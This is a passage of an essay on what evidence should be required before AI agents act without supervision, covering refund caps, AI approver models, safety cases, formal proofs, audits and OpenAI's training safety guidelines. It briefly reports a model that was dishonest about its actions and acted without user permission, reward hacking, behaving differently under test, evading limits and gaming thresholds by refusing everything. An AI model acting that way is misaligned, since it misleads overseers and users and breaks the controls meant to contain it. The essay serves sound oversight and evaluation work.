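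Staged deployment also assumes that the early failures are tolerable. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that putting cars on the road before they are nearly flawless improves them faster and could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. The argument is strong if the early cars are at least as safe as the drivers they replace. But one bad failure can stop the learning. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes were enough to shut down automated driving programmes. In one, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in the other, a Cruise car dragged one. An owner who makes the same argument for an agent needs to know how often people make serious mistakes in the same job, and few have measured it.

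### Limits on the damage

An owner can also reduce what a failure costs. After only 300 clean runs, an agent with 1,000 jobs a day could still make ten bad refunds a day. If the payment system allows only one refund per order and blocks any above $50 unless a person approves it, those ten would cost at most $500. The owner may accept that risk without further testing.

This works only if the agent can't get around the limit. Pan and colleagues recommend turning an agent's instructions into permissions and checks that it can't waive, and giving it no more authority than untrusted software. A limit on each payment also has to cover every way the agent can spend money. Some harms can't be usefully capped. For example, nobody can recall a customer's medical record once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

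A second AI model that approves each action is a weaker safeguard than a fixed limit. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful on 1% of jobs and the second model misses 1% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, harm gets through on 1 job in 10,000. But if both models misread the same unusual requests, and the second model therefore misses half of the agent's harmful actions, harm gets through on 1 job in 200. Littlewood and Strigini report that conventional programs written by separate teams also tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder for everyone. A fixed $50 limit on refunds doesn't have this problem, and engineers can test it far more thoroughly than the agent.

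## What should be proved before an agent acts without supervision?

An owner who has capped each refund at $50 and seen 3,000 test runs without a failure knows roughly how much a refund agent's mistakes could cost. Someone still has to decide whether that is enough to remove the person who approves the refunds. The main proposals for making that decision are minimum scores that rise with the agent's independence, failure targets borrowed from engineering, written safety cases, and mathematical proof.

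### Thresholds that rise with autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues want reliability requirements to rise with an agent's autonomy, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for an agent that acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from an isolated pilot into real use. *Key Findings*, the Princeton project's online summary, goes further and calls for reliability certification before deployment.

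The reason for a rising threshold is easy to put in numbers. If an agent fails on a share $f$ of jobs and a reviewer catches a share $c$ of those failures, the share of jobs that go wrong unnoticed is

$$h = f(1-c)$$

If an agent succeeds on 90% of jobs and a reviewer catches 95% of its failures, 0.5% of jobs go wrong. Without the reviewer, the agent would need a 99.5% success rate to do as well. But if the reviewer is tired and catches only half of the failures, 5% of jobs go wrong, so anyone who approves an agent to work under review should also measure how many failures the reviewer catches.

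The agent's ability to predict its failures also matters. An agent that succeeds at 90% of its jobs could do those alone if it recognised every job it was about to fail and handed it to a person. Setting a threshold for discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, may therefore help an owner more than raising the threshold for accuracy.

Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Princeton proposes specific minimum scores. An owner can calculate one from the cost of a check and the cost of a missed mistake. If a check costs $10, the maximum failure rate is 5% when a missed mistake costs $200, as in the earlier example, and 0.1% when it costs $10,000. This calculation counts only the owner's losses and leaves out harm to others, such as a customer whose address the agent leaks. That is a good reason for someone other than the owner to set the threshold.

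High thresholds also need very accurate graders. A grader that misses half of an agent's failures makes a 2% failure rate look like 1%. A grader that rejects 1% of correct work gives a flawless agent a score of 99%, so the agent would fail a 99.5% threshold. If about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, no agent could score 99% on those tasks without passing many broken ones.

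### Failure targets from aviation and industry

Aviation regulators base the permitted failure rate on how bad the failure would be. FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance on large aeroplanes from the US Federal Aviation Administration, uses these limits:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
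| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

The limit in the last row applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, of which a large aeroplane has many, although Rabanser and colleagues describe it as a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours, and dividing that among an assumed 100 conditions gives one per billion hours for each. To set an equivalent target for an agent, its owner would first have to list the ways it could cause a disaster and choose a unit of use, such as the job or the tool call.

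Authors also misquote IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2010). At the highest of its four safety integrity levels, level 4, a system that acts only on demand may fail dangerously on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. For a system in continuous operation, the range is from one dangerous failure in a billion hours to one in 100 million. Rabanser and colleagues give the level 4 requirement as a probability below 1 in 100,000, without mentioning the mode of operation. In the standard, 1 in 100,000 is the lowest rate that a developer may claim for a single on-demand system, because IEC considered it the best that relatively complex systems could achieve at the time.

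These figures also don't have to come from counting failures. IEC accepts that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, which come from faults in a system's specification or design, but it lets a developer treat the target as achieved once the system meets all of the standard's requirements. Most of an AI agent's mistakes resemble systematic failures more than failures from worn-out parts. A claim that an agent had reached level 4 would therefore assume that requirements written for conventional electronics also control a language model's mistakes, which nobody has shown.

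The FAA is similarly cautious about numerical criteria. It introduced them in 1982 to supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance.

The FAA's rule on single failures is easier to apply to agents than its numbers are. No single failure may be catastrophic, and designers must assume that each one will happen, however improbable it is. The FAA also counts several failures as one if the applicant can't show that they are independent. Under such a rule, an agent that could delete a company's only copy of its customer database would be unacceptable no matter how many clean runs it had completed. A backup that the agent can't reach would help, but adding a second AI model to approve deletions would help only if the owner could show that the two models don't make the same mistakes.

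The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems. Applicants can then use development assurance, a planned search for errors in the requirements, the design and its implementation. The search must be more rigorous when a failure would do more harm. An agent's developer could check the scaffold, the permissions and the payment software in the same way. The model is harder to check this way, because training produces its billions of parameters without a written requirement for any of them.

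### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper does not cover companies that build products on those models, but the method works for them too.

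A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects the two, usually through smaller claims. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 refund requests a day and can tolerate an average loss of $60 a day from wrong refunds. The main claim of its safety case might be that this version of the agent can handle refunds of up to $50 unsupervised without exceeding that loss or exposing customers' data.

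| Smaller claim | Evidence | How a bad metric would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues a wrong refund on at most 1 request in 1,000 | 3,000 varied requests from the shop's records, with no wrong refund found | The grader overlooks half of all wrong refunds |
| No refund above $50 goes out without a person's approval | Tests of the payment software | The tests cover cards but not gift vouchers |
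| The agent doesn't reveal one customer's details to another | A review of the full transcripts | The grader looks only at the final database |
| Staff stop the agent within an hour of a serious mistake | Timed drills with deliberate mistakes | The shop counts answered alarms and ignores mistakes that raise none |

Multiplying the first two results gives the maximum daily loss. At most one wrong refund a day, at no more than $50 each, costs at most $50, which is within the limit. But if the grader misses half of all wrong refunds, the same clean record shows only that the error rate is at most 1 in 500. The loss could then reach $100 a day, and the main claim fails.

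Unlike an average success rate, a safety case shows which claims depend on the grader. The $50 limit holds even if the grader is poor. The privacy claim has no other safeguard, so the shop should check the transcripts more carefully or give the agent access to only one customer's records at a time.

The argument also holds only if future requests resemble the 3,000 in the test and nobody changes the model, instructions or tools. Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document, called a reliability case, that lists which changes require new evidence.

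Whoever writes a safety case usually wants the system approved, and a well-organised argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. OpenAI's guidelines for its own training runs are meant to counter this. According to Bu, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a different team member must look for holes in the case and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must then respond.

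### Proof of a bounded property

Tests sample an agent's behaviour, whereas a proof covers every case its assumptions allow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should aim for quantitative safety guarantees. Its approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a precise specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

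Nobody can do this for everything a language-model agent might do in a shop, but a programmer can prove something useful about the software around it. Let $P$ be what a customer paid for an order and $R$ the total refunded so far. The payment program allows a new refund $x$ only if

$$R + x \le P$$

At the start $R$ is 0, so it doesn't exceed $P$. Each refund the program allows keeps $R$ at or below $P$, and each one it rejects leaves $R$ unchanged. Refunds on an order therefore never exceed the payment, whatever the agent requests and however often. The proof needs no assumptions about the agent, so it remains valid when the shop switches models.

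But the proof assumes that the program handles one request at a time. Suppose a customer paid $100 and the agent sends two refund requests for $60 at once. If the program checks both before recording either, both checks use a refund total of zero, and the program pays out $120. The model in the proof doesn't cover this case, and it also wouldn't cover a second way to return the customer's money, such as store credit.

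Choosing what to prove is also difficult. The shop can prove that refunds never exceed payments, but this doesn't establish that the customer returned anything. "Treat customers fairly" is closer to what the shop wants, but nobody can state it precisely enough to prove. Rabanser and colleagues suggest combining instructions in ordinary language with a formal limit, such as a ban on deleting files outside a working folder. They leave open whether small verified components around an agent can provide meaningful guarantees.

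Defenders of formal methods can reply that every safety argument relies on a model of the world, and that a proof at least requires people to write the model down. This helps with payments, file access and spending limits, where engineers control most of what the model has to describe. It helps much less when the harm depends on how a customer will interpret a message.

### Who checks the evidence?

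All four standards depend on someone examining the evidence, and reviewers differ in what they can see and in who can stop them from reporting what they see.

| Reviewer | What they can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything | Chooses what to test and publish |
| An outside tester who uses the normal interface | Behaviour on tasks the tester chooses | Can't see discarded runs, and may not see the model's full reasoning |
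| An outside evaluator with internal access | Potentially logs, unreleased models and training runs | Depends on the developer's permission |
| An auditor with legal powers | Whatever the law opens to inspection | May have a duty to check procedures but not measurements |

An outside tester can choose tasks and a grader that don't favor the agent, which removes one of the developer's main advantages. Access to internal records would also let the tester look for deleted failures. But more access doesn't guarantee independence. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

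A law can require a developer to cooperate with an audit even when the results embarrass it. The auditor still needs to establish that the tests can detect failure, as well as confirm that the company ran the ones it promised. An auditor could truthfully certify that an agent had completed τ-bench's airline tasks without noticing that an agent can pass many of them by doing nothing.

### What developers have promised

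In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged that his company would do the same. These promises are about access, which could lead to better measurement if the evaluators are allowed to rerun graders, read discarded trajectories and publish their findings without needing permission.

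OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

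The proposal comes closer than most to requiring valid measurement. Bu reports that it asks developers to review training data, adjust graders and repair environments in which a model can score highly by reward hacking. Developers should also track whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. They must store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter, and a run stops automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time.

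The head of safety, the chief scientist and a senior research leader, who all work for OpenAI, review each case, and any of them can veto the run. The guidelines would give auditors enough access to check the case's claims, but developers would decide whether training goes ahead.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company was using safety cases by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from isolated research to employee use, and another before external release. This resembles the rising thresholds that Rabanser and colleagues recommend, since each stage gives the model more access. The process remains largely internal, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them.

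OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after an internal review in which the model tested worse than its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. A benchmark that checks only whether the agent finished the job could have missed both problems.

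OpenAI also wants competitors to accept shared rules, arguing that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary dated 1 December, describes a proposal that would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before exceeding each agreed capability limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how a developer would pass. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. It could help decide when a check is due, but it doesn't measure whether an agent will respect a limit on refunds.

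thezvi also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, with the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could settle some of these details. Its standards will be more useful to outsiders if they specify how accurate a grader must be as well as which risks to test.

### What governments ask for

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Six large technology companies signed it, but it is voluntary. A company could appoint an auditor under the accord without giving that auditor the means to test a metric.

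Transparency laws require developers to explain their practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that describes how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Outsiders can use such a document to hold a company to its own procedures, but not to find out whether its tests give correct results.

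Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An annual duty is stronger than a pledge, but the audits will improve measurement only if auditors examine tasks and graders as well as compliance. California's registry of AI auditors shows who offers audits, but a buyer would still need to ask a listed auditor how often its methods miss a failure.

NIST's guidance deals most directly with validity. Its January 2026 draft on benchmarks covers how to design, run and report an evaluation. Pan and colleagues describe a newer NIST draft, TEVV-Athlon, with four stages: state the objectives, build an evaluation for the context, take measurements, and question the resulting evidence. If a grader ignores leaked records, an evaluator should discover it in the last stage. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, so a developer can skip it.

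Most of these measures concern companies that develop frontier models, not a shop that gives one of those models access to its payment system. The shop does face legal liability. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible. Liability gives owners a reason to test their agents, but it applies only after someone has suffered a loss and can prove it.

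### Would strict standards do more harm than good?

Small developers may not be able to afford the evidence. Thirty thousand runs cost about $55,000 at the prices in an earlier section, not including the cost of checking the results. That is a significant expense for a company of three people, though not for OpenAI.

Aviation regulators require less evidence where less can go wrong. The FAA doesn't require a numerical analysis for minor failures. For passenger entertainment, the maker mainly has to show that the equipment can't interfere with anything important. By the same reasoning, the developer of an agent that drafts emails might only have to show that it can't send them. The FAA also lets applicants cite experience from other aeroplanes if they show that it is valid for theirs, so a model provider could supply part of the evidence and leave the developer to test its own instructions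 and tools. An agent that can delete a customer's records should still meet the full standard, even if its developer is small, because the customer loses just as much.

Audits could also become paperwork. Under IEC 61508, for example, a developer can claim a failure rate by meeting a list of requirements. An auditor can guard against this with checks that the developer could fail even with complete documentation. For instance, the auditor could secretly insert 20 wrong refunds into the shop's test records. If the shop's grader finds 12, it catches roughly 60% of wrong refunds (95% confidence interval 36% to 81%), and the shop's 3,000 clean runs support a limit of about 1 in 600 instead of 1 in 1,000.

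Developers can also game thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising for reliability scores without fixing the underlying failures could create a false sense of security. An agent that refuses every request is perfectly consistent and may never break a rule, so it would pass a standard with thresholds only for consistency and compliance. It would fail if the standard also required a minimum success rate.

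Repeated attempts are harder to prevent. Suppose the standard requires 300 runs without a serious failure. An agent that fails seriously on 1% of jobs has about a 5% chance of passing. If its developer makes trivial changes and resubmits it nine times, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 40%. The evaluator can reduce this problem by recording every attempt, requiring a longer test after each failed attempt, and keeping the tasks secret. Some gaming will probably remain under any fixed rule, so regulators would need to compare test results with incidents in actual use.

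The objection about lost benefits is strongest where people already do the job badly. If staff issue wrong refunds on 2% of requests and the agent would do so on 1%, a shop with 1,000 requests a day issues ten extra wrong refunds for each day of delay. RAND made a similar argument for putting automated cars on the road before they are nearly flawless. OpenAI acknowledges that its own requirements slow the release of models.

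Supervised use provides part of the benefit, because an agent that is 90% accurate can prepare refunds for a person to approve while the shop collects evidence. But review takes staff time, and a shop that insists on near-perfection could keep reviewing refunds long after the agent has become more accurate than its employees. The employees' error rate is a reasonable standard for refunds but a poor one for deleting the customer database, which the employees may never have done. The shop can decide the two separately, letting the agent issue small refunds while withholding permission to delete anything.
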